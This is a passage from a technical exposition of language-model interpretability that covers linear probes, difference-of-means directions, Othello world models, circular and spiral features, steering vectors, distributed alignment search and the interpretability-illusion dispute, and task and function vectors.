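The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second counts the nonzero activations, though in practice a smoother penalty has to replace the count so that gradient descent can work. Each column of *D* is a candidate concept direction, which a person then has to label. Lee and colleagues mention one in the small model Pythia-70M that responded to words beginning with "w". The method assumes a version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a large set. If a concept has some other form, the autoencoder will still approximate it with directions.

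### When a probe and a difference of means disagree

In the earlier example of overlapping features, "cat" had the direction (1, 0) and "happy" had (1, 1). Suppose each concept is either present or absent, and the hidden state is the sum of the directions that are present. This gives four possible hidden states:

| Sentence about | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) |
| something happy, no cat | (1, 1) |
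| a cat, not happy | (1, 0) |
| a happy cat | (2, 1) |

If all four are equally common, the average hidden state is (1.5, 0.5) with a cat and (0.5, 0.5) without one. The difference of means is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction of "cat". But this direction makes a poor classifier, because an unhappy sentence with a cat and a happy sentence without one both score 1 along it.

A probe has to separate those two. The widest-margin boundary has the weights (1, −1), the same as the earlier probe that cancelled out "happy", which give both cat states a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. The probe's direction is therefore 45 degrees from the difference of means, although both methods used the same data.

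The two concepts may also be correlated in the data. If three-quarters of the cat sentences are happy but only a quarter of the others are, the averages become (1.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.25). Their difference is now (1.5, 0.5), which is tilted about 18 degrees from "cat" towards "happy". The widest-margin probe is still (1, −1), because the same four points occur.

Marks and Tegmark use the case of overlapping directions to argue for the difference of means. They also give a correction for when you want to classify new examples from the same dataset:

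$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data after subtracting each class's own average. If the sentences are equally common and the data contain a little random noise (without it, $\Sigma$ has no inverse), the correction turns (1, 0) into approximately (1, −1). The difference of means estimates the displacement that adding a cat causes, while the probe is built to detect whether a cat is present. The displacement estimate becomes less accurate as the dataset becomes less balanced.

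### Word analogies

The oldest evidence comes from static word vectors and uses the difference within a single pair. To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the vector offset method searches the vocabulary for

$$\arg\max_{y} \cos(y,\; c - a + b)$$

leaving out *a*, *b* and *c* themselves. The two very different GloVe scores mentioned earlier come from different sets of vectors. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, found the same contrast within a single set. Their GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on a new test with 99,200 questions about 40 relations.

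The Google test was easier partly because 57% of its semantic questions were about countries and their capitals, which the method handles well. Gladkova and colleagues also built vectors from counts of which words occur together, and these had much the same strengths and weaknesses as GloVe. One set of these vectors correctly answered 77% of the questions about capitals and 71% of those about regular plurals, but only 25% of those about male–female pairs and none of those about pairs like "fox" and "den" or "life" and "lifeless".

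The vectors may encode a relation even when the analogy gives a wrong answer. For example, completing "cherry is to red as potato is to" tended to give "potatoes", because that was the nearest word. But the low scores do rule out a constant offset as the way word vectors generally encode relations. Even for gender, the standard textbook case, the method fails more often than it succeeds.

### Othello, and the choice of label

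In a game, unlike in ordinary text, researchers know the true state at every moment. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, where players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes recovered the board from the hidden states far better than linear ones, which looked like evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

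Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same eight-layer model but changed the labels. They labeled each square as belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), to the opponent ("yours"), or to nobody, rather than as black, white or empty. They fitted a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games.

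| Probe | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear, on a model with random weights | 34–37% |
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63–99% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 91–99.6% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game would score 61.8%, so the linear black/white probe had learned little.

Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours" works because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. Recovering the colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that, because the same ownership means opposite colours on successive turns. A nonlinear probe can combine them itself, so its results depended partly on what the model represents and partly on what the probe could compute.

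Later work supports the reinterpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "my piece" succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. An unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and the models had learned similar board features. Bartoszcze and colleagues nonetheless cite the 2022 result as a sign that complex representations are highly non-linear. After the relabelling, it can't support that conclusion, because a failed linear probe is evidence only that the model doesn't linearly represent the labels the researcher chose.

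### Places, dates and facts

Linear probes can also recover quantities from the hidden states of language models trained on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues report that Gurnee and Tegmark found separate directions for the latitude and longitude of places, as well as directions for the release dates of books and other works, in the LLaMA-2 and Pythia families. The probes' accuracy levelled off about halfway through the layers.

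A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" connects a subject to an object, so a direction for either one alone doesn't capture it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula can take every subject of a relation to its object:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here *s* is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer, and *o* is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The formula generalizes the fixed offset of the word analogies, which is the case where *W* leaves every vector unchanged. To estimate *W*, Merullo and colleagues measured how small changes in *s* affect *o* and averaged the result over eight examples of the relation. They then used *W* to edit *s*, for example to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Their main score, which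 they call causality, is the share of these edits that work.

Merullo and colleagues did this for 25 relations and counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training data. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score (*r* = 0.82). Causality rose above 0.9 once pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. They also tested eight checkpoints saved during OLMo's training, and relations that passed the co-occurrence threshold early had high causality scores early.

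This partly explains why some relations are linear and others aren't, which the proofs about the softmax don't settle. But it is still a correlation. Models also know frequent facts best, and accuracy correlated with causality too. For the relation between a star and its constellation, accuracy was high even though the pairs had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but causality was only 44%. The model evidently retrieves many of these facts in a way that one linear map doesn't describe. A cleaner test would be to train models on text in which the researchers control the co-occurrence counts.

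### Circles, spirals and onions

A single direction is a poor fit for the days of the week. It would put them in order from Monday to Sunday, with the two ends far apart, although Monday follows Sunday. A circle avoids this, with day *k* at the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and of the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. They grouped sparse autoencoder decoder columns that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components.

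Two ordinary directions also span a plane, so a plane of hidden states is not always a counterexample. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently. A circle passes because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually active.

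The circle also shows a weakness of sparse autoencoders. Two columns could span the whole plane, but the penalty discourages using both at once, so training tends to produce many columns pointing at different parts of the circle. Someone who inspected these columns one by one would see separate features and miss the shape. Simpler methods can recover the shape if you already know what to look for. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, averaged the hidden states for each weekday over a set of template sentences and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The autoencoder provided a way to find the circle without knowing in advance to look for weekdays.

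Engels and colleagues had found that an early hour moves a weekday towards the day before and a late hour moves it towards the day after, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta and colleagues then tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and saw the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekdays about as much. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. Hidden states from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters, with little in the gaps. The circle is therefore better understood as seven points in calendar order, which still need a plane rather than a single direction.

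Numbers have a more elaborate shape. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the hidden state for a number *a* as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

*C* is a matrix of fitted coefficients. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each cosine–sine pair goes round a circle once each time the number increases by *T*, so the entries together trace a spiral. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same coordinates on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only in the first entry and on the circle with period 100. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because our number system has base 10, so the formula doesn't come purely from the data. As with the weekdays, the spiral curves inside a flat subspace, here of at most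 nine dimensions. It is therefore evidence against the idea that a single direction represents the concept, but it is consistent with a linear subspace doing so.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies gated recurrent units trained to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and update a single vector. The smallest ones stored tokens from different positions at different magnitudes, in concentric layers, instead of giving each position its own direction.

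A simplified version with a single coordinate shows why no direction can read this. Let each of two tokens be +1 or −1, and store the sequence as the first token plus a tenth of the second:

| First token | Second token | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 |

The sign of the position on the line gives the first token. The second token alternates along the line, so no single threshold separates its two values. Reading it takes a nonlinear procedure in which you identify the first token, subtract its contribution and read what is left.

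The onion code refutes linearity itself, at least for these networks. But it was the only solution found in networks with a hidden state of 48 or 64 dimensions, whereas those with 128 or more learned a linear subspace for each position. The smaller networks may have learned the onion code because they lacked space for a linear one. A large transformer has thousands of dimensions, and attention gives it access to earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to pack them all into one vector. The result proves that training can produce a non-linear code, but it gives little reason to expect the onion code in a large language model.

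### Other layers, other data, further training

A concept direction that fits one layer and one dataset may not fit others. Marks and Tegmark compared the direction separating true from false statements about which country a city is in with the direction for the same statements after inserting "not". In LLaMA-2 13B, these two true-false directions were opposite in early layers, then roughly perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. The true-false directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but aligned in the 70B model.

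The likely cause is that a probe can learn a feature that merely correlates with truth. For the plain city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned to the text was 0.85. With "not" inserted, it was −0.63, because the model assigns a higher probability to "The city of Paris is not in France" than to its true alternatives. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did much better, with over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. Mixing statements with their opposites breaks the correlation between truth and other features, and the transfer to a new topic is much stronger evidence for a general truth direction than a high score on any one dataset.

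Further training can also move a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared reasoning prompts with factual recall prompts in Qwen3-0.6B, using collections of mathematics problems and trivia questions. A difference of means correctly separated 99.75% of the 400 prompts, the same as a probe using all 1,024 dimensions. Nabi repeated the analysis on a public version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. The separation was still nearly perfect, but the new difference of means had an average cosine of 0.45 with the old one, an angle of about 63 degrees.

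Unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so the old direction had not disappeared, but it had rotated enough that anyone using it to monitor the model would need to check it again. The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning itself. A simple classifier that used only which words the prompts contained scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation, so the direction could represent mathematical vocabulary. The experiment also covers only one small model, and Nabi didn't carry out the further training, so it is hard to say what caused the rotation.

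### Decodable information may go unused

All these methods test whether the model forms a concept, not whether any later layer uses it. A probe can find a concept that the model doesn't use because a hidden state retains a great deal about the input. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from any hidden state that preserved the moves, even if the model never did so. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum of the hidden state's values makes this less likely, but a linear probe can still find a by-product of some other computation.

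Nanda and colleagues found a hint of this in their own model. From about the middle of the game, the hidden states often contained the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. In those cases the model can't have derived the moves from the full board. They suggest it uses simpler cues late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

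A shape found in the hidden states may also play no part in the model's computation. Engels and colleagues mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 that played no causal role, and Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute its answer. A direction's classification accuracy also doesn't show how much it affects the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark's directions from probes and from differences of means classified statements with similar accuracy, but adding them to the hidden states changed the model's answers by very different amounts.

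## Testing directions by changing hidden states

A probe may find a direction that separates positive film reviews from negative ones even if later layers do not respond to it. To test whether they do, researchers change the hidden state along that direction while the model runs and compare the outputs. Suppose the model is given the text "The acting was dreadful and the plot". If a change along the sentiment direction makes it continue with praise, later layers respond to that direction.

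### Three ways to change a hidden state

Steering adds a multiple of a concept vector *s* to the hidden state *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda s$$

The vector *s* is often a difference of means, and here it points from negative reviews to positive ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes towards complaint instead of praise.

Ablation by projection removes the part of the hidden state that lies along a vector *v* of length 1:

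$$h \leftarrow h - (v^{\top}h)\,v$$

After the subtraction, every hidden state has the value zero along *v*. If the model represents sentiment only along *v*, it should no longer be able to tell praise from complaint. The vector *v* must have length 1, because with a length of 2 the formula would subtract four times the correct amount.

Patching uses two prompts. You save the hidden state $h_A$ from prompt *A*, run the model on prompt *B*, and replace only the part of $h_B$ along *v*:

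$$h_B \leftarrow h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

If *A* is a positive review and *B* a negative one, patching *A*'s value along *v* into *B* should change only *B*'s sentiment. To patch a subspace of several dimensions, you patch the value along each of several perpendicular directions that span it. An advantage of patching is that the model itself produced the new value along *v*, whereas steering with a large $\lambda$ can push the hidden state to values that never occur on real text.

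Yao and colleagues point out that steering depends on the length and sign of a vector, while projection depends only on the line through it. The result of projection also depends on whether you project out a displacement or a probe. In the earlier example, "cat" had the direction (1, 0), "happy" had the direction (1, 1), and the probe for "happy" was (0, 1). Projecting out the displacement for "happy", (1, 1), gives a happy cat and an unhappy cat the same hidden state, so the information about happiness is gone. Projecting out the probe instead turns the state for a happy sentence without a cat, (1, 1), into (1, 0), which is the state for an unhappy cat.

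### How often steering fails

Early steering vectors were the difference in hidden states between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". A later method, contrastive activation addition, averages this difference over many pairs. For sentiment, you could ask "Are you feeling happy today?", append "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and subtract one hidden state from the other at the answer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One set measures a preference for immediate rewards, with questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

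For each set, Braun computed a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, and tested it on 500 other questions. The effect on a question is the change in the score of the answer that matches the behaviour, $y^+$, relative to the score of the other answer, $y^-$:

$$\Delta = \big[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

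The average effect was positive, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. In the six sets where steering worked best, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts. Effects of that size multiply the odds of the intended answer by about 8 to 23. In the six sets where steering worked worst, it made the intended answer less likely for about half of the questions.

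Two geometric properties of the training data predicted which sets would do well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference vector of each pair. The other is how well the positive and negative hidden states separate along the steering direction, which Braun measured as

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

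where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two groups after projection onto that direction. Both properties correlated significantly with larger effects and fewer reversals.

The differences within pairs varied considerably in direction, even for behaviours that were easy to steer. In the most steerable sets, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as their mean. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled when averaged. If all the differences in a set had the same length, their average cosine with the mean would be about 0.5 in the best sets and less than 0.25 in the worst.

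Braun also projected the hidden states onto directions that linear classifiers had learned. The two groups overlapped little or not at all along these directions, even in a set that was hard to steer. This separation is weak evidence about the model, since a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some with an explicit instruction or five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind was clearly best, and mostly the same sets were easy or hard to steer whichever kind was used. So successful steering with a vector doesn't show that its direction is the only one that works for that behaviour.

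Prompts with instructions or worked examples produced higher directional agreement but not better steering, which also weakens the case that agreement causes steering to succeed. A likely reason is that an instruction shared by all the positive prompts adds nearly the same vector to every difference, whether or not that vector affects the answers. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational and cover one model and one question format.

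Braun's explanation is that the hard behaviours have non-linear representations, which no constant vector can approximate well. That is possible, but the differences could also point in different directions if a behaviour occupies a flat subspace of several dimensions.

### Distributed alignment search

Steering vectors are derived from the hidden states alone, whereas distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that plays a particular role in a hypothesised algorithm. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed the method, describe it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

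Suppose you think a model completes film reviews in two steps, first working out whether the review is positive and then choosing a suitable word. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, sentiment. To look for it, you rotate the hidden state with a matrix *R*, swap the first *k* rotated coordinates between two prompts, and rotate back:

$$h_B \leftarrow R^{\top}\big(P R\,h_A + (I-P)\,R\,h_B\big)$$

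Here *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero. For every pair of prompts, the algorithm predicts what the output should be if *B* had *A*'s sentiment. Gradient descent adjusts *R* until the model's outputs match these predictions as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. When *k* is 1, the method amounts to learning the direction *v* in the patching formula.

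The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of tested swaps after which the model gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a twelve-layer transformer. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model completes it with "Mary". The hypothesised variable is whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. If the learned direction carries the variable, the patch should make the model answer "John".

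On average, the unmodified model scored the right name about 3.5 higher than the wrong one, which means odds of about 33 to 1. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced this gap. At 100% the two names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. All patches are at the last token in layer 8, counting from 0, and the test prompts used names and sentence templates that did not occur in training.

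| What they patched | Reduction of the gap | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Feed-forward block, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Changing one direction out of 768 in the residual stream flipped three-quarters of the answers. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and flipped about 70% of the answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. They also identified the attention block of layer 8 as the main source of the information. A learned direction scored about 11% in the residual stream before that block, 48% in the block's output and 69% in the residual stream after the layer.

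Oddly, replacing the activity of all the feed-forward neurons did not narrow the gap, but replacing one direction within that activity nearly halved it.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues think the feed-forward direction works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that copies a number *x* to its output:

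$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ could change the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Patching the value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. A correct patch should also produce 5, but this one left $h_3$ unchanged. The difference between the inputs on $h_1$ determined the size of the change, and the change activated $h_2$.

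The same effect can occur in GPT-2 Small. Each feed-forward block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so its second matrix maps at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity to zero. Activity in those dimensions can still depend on the order of the names. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction of the gap fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the residual stream, they removed the part that three later attention heads known to copy the name can't read, and the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

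They call the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. They could find such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the directions don't depend on what the block has learned. They acknowledge that the block might instead contain two subspaces that both carry the name order but normally cancel out, and that the patch might change only one of them. They can't rule this out for any single block. But their analysis predicts an apparently meaningful direction in every feed-forward block between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it, and they find it implausible that all these blocks contain cancelling pairs.

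Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Hidden states vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to exclude the dimensions that the next matrix sends to zero. A direction that faithfully describes the variation may therefore have components in some of those dimensions.

To support this, they apply the test to $h_3$ itself, the unit that does carry the number. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights send to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. But this result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again, and so does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) after the same two steps. With only one output number, the remainder of any direction that affects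 the output lies along (0, 2, 1), so the toy network can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's feed-forward block has 768 output dimensions, so this problem doesn't arise there.

Wu and colleagues also object that flipping 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of the original prompts right and their own studies often reach about 85%. They show that the gap can be a misleading measure: if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but nothing of interest has happened. This is less of a concern for GPT-2, where reducing the average gap by 46.7% would take the odds in favor of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without flipping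 the answer by itself.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Makelov and colleagues trained directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only produce the answer it was trained to produce, and that a proper test needs many training pairs and separate test pairs. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names.

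The two groups largely agree on the facts, and neither thinks the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes much to the name task. They disagree about whether the method gave a misleading result or a correctly low score. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution to a position passes through it, so none can bypass a patch there.

### Why the map has to be restricted

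Distributed alignment search rotates the hidden state, swaps coordinates and rotates back, but any reversible map could replace the rotation. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that if the map can be arbitrarily non-linear, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network, so a perfect score would give no information about how the network works.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a network has memorised one word for each of four reviews, and its hidden state is a single number that identifies the review:

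| Review | Hidden state | Output | Value under the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, positive | 1 | good | (positive, English) |
| French, negative | 2 | mauvais | (negative, French) |
| English, negative | 3 | bad | (negative, English) |
| French, positive | 4 | bon | (positive, French) |

To give state 3 the sentiment of state 4, you replace (negative, English) with (positive, English), map back to state 1, and get "good". The network only memorised four answers, but every such swap works, so it perfectly matches an algorithm that determines sentiment and language separately and then combines them. The separation into two variables comes entirely from the map. Another map would match the same network equally well to an algorithm whose first variable groups "good" with "mauvais" and "bad" with "bon".

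A rotation can't do this, because with a one-coordinate hidden state you can only swap everything or nothing. A high score is therefore informative partly because the method allows only linear maps. This restriction also means the method jointly tests whether the model has the variable and whether it stores it in a linear subspace. In the onion code described earlier, the second token is present in the hidden state, but no rotation would isolate it.

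This limits how far results from these methods support the linear representation hypothesis in general. A method that can only return linear subspaces can't reveal that a concept has some other form. Lee and colleagues list more than 30 papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering, probes and sparse autoencoders. Researchers could allow mildly non-linear maps and test them on new inputs, which would rule out the lookup table above because it has no output for a fifth review.

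### Changing an answer without finding its source

Fact editing shows that an intervention can change what a model says without explaining how the model produces its answers. ROME, an editing method that Makelov and colleagues examine, changes one feed-forward matrix so that a model gives a new answer about a subject, such as a different city for the Eiffel Tower. Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

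Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each direction that the feed-forward matrix normally sends to zero, the interventions had almost no effect, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer. A successful edit can therefore create a new route to an answer, so it doesn't establish that the model stored the old answer in that layer.

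If adding a sentiment vector to a model's hidden states turns a complaint into praise, later layers can respond to that vector. But the model may normally use another direction, or several, when it reads a review. If disabling a component has no effect, the model may still normally use it, because other components sometimes compensate.

To argue that a model ordinarily uses a direction, researchers need evidence about what writes to it and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues found this evidence for the name-order direction in the residual stream. On unmodified prompts, the hidden states for the two name orders separate clearly along this direction, and attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. They also calculated, without using distributed alignment search, which direction most affects where the three later heads attend. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78,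 compared with about 0.03 for a typical random direction.

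## Vectors that stand for a task

The name-order direction in GPT-2 Small encodes a fact about the prompt. A rule such as "give the opposite" is harder to store in a vector, because the right output depends on the input. A vector could store the rule by making later layers apply it to whatever word is there. The rule can't be a fixed step like the one from "king" to "queen". If adding *v* took every word to its antonym, then hot + *v* = cold and cold + *v* = hot, so 2*v* = 0, and adding *v* would change nothing.

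Two groups independently found vectors that stand for a task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) call theirs task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) call theirs function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Both groups extract a vector from prompts with examples and insert it into a prompt without any.

### Two extraction procedures

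A capable model continues the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow". It produces this answer at the last arrow, so the hidden state there should contain the task by some middle layer. But that state may also contain information about "fast", or even part of the answer. Hendel and colleagues therefore end the prompt with a dummy query, such as "old", instead of "fast", and save the hidden state at the last arrow after layer *L*. Then they run the model on "fast →" alone, replacing the arrow's hidden state after layer *L* with the saved one. If the model answers "slow", its information about the task must have come from that one vector. They choose *L* by testing different layers on separate data, and middle layers work best.

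Todd and colleagues look for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token:

1. They run the model on many antonym prompts and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head *j* in layer $\ell$ $\bar a_{\ell j}$.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", so that the prompt no longer demonstrates a rule.
3. They run the model on the shuffled prompt but replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "slow" rises.
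4. They repeat this for every head, average the effects over many tasks, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects.
5. They add up the antonym averages of those heads:

$$v_{\text{antonym}} = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}$$

The set contains only 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads (28 layers of 16). The same ten are used for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks. They attend mostly to the example outputs, here "cold" and "small". Todd and colleagues add the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the hidden state.

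### Accuracy without examples

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models. With a task vector and no examples, the models kept 80–90% of their ordinary accuracy with examples, compared with 10–20% when they had neither. Todd and colleagues report these averages for six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French:

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
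|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

They counted only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so prompting with those examples would score 100%. Without examples, GPT-J's vectors therefore recover a little over half of what the examples provide. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of word expected, which probably explains much of the difference between the two settings. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors scored 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

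Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole hidden state to GPT-J, accuracy without examples was only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues got much better results from whole hidden states, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead of adding to it, used different tasks, and searched for the best layer.

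Hendel and colleagues tested whether a vector that works in an empty prompt also affects the answer when examples are present. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. After examples of turning verbs into the past tense, the model given the vector for the "-ing" form produced that form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the inserted vector determined the answer 77% and 78% of the time. In all three cases, the later layers could still attend to the examples in the prompt.

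The vectors also work in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. GPT-J completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with an antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

Two results from Todd and colleagues fit the idea that such a vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, rather than simply making certain output words more likely. They converted the antonym vector into scores over the vocabulary, as a model does with its final hidden state, and the top tokens included "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". They then built a new vector that matched the 100 highest-scoring tokens, but it produced the right antonym only 4.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the original. The original vector also lost most of its effect when they added it in late layers.

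### Combining tasks by addition

If a vector can switch on a task, adding vectors might switch on a combination of tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). From these they built a vector for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

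$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

This is the "king" and "queen" arithmetic applied to tasks. It should work if each vector is the sum of a part *s*, for which word to select, and a part *t*, for what to do with it:

$$(s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (s_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = s_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

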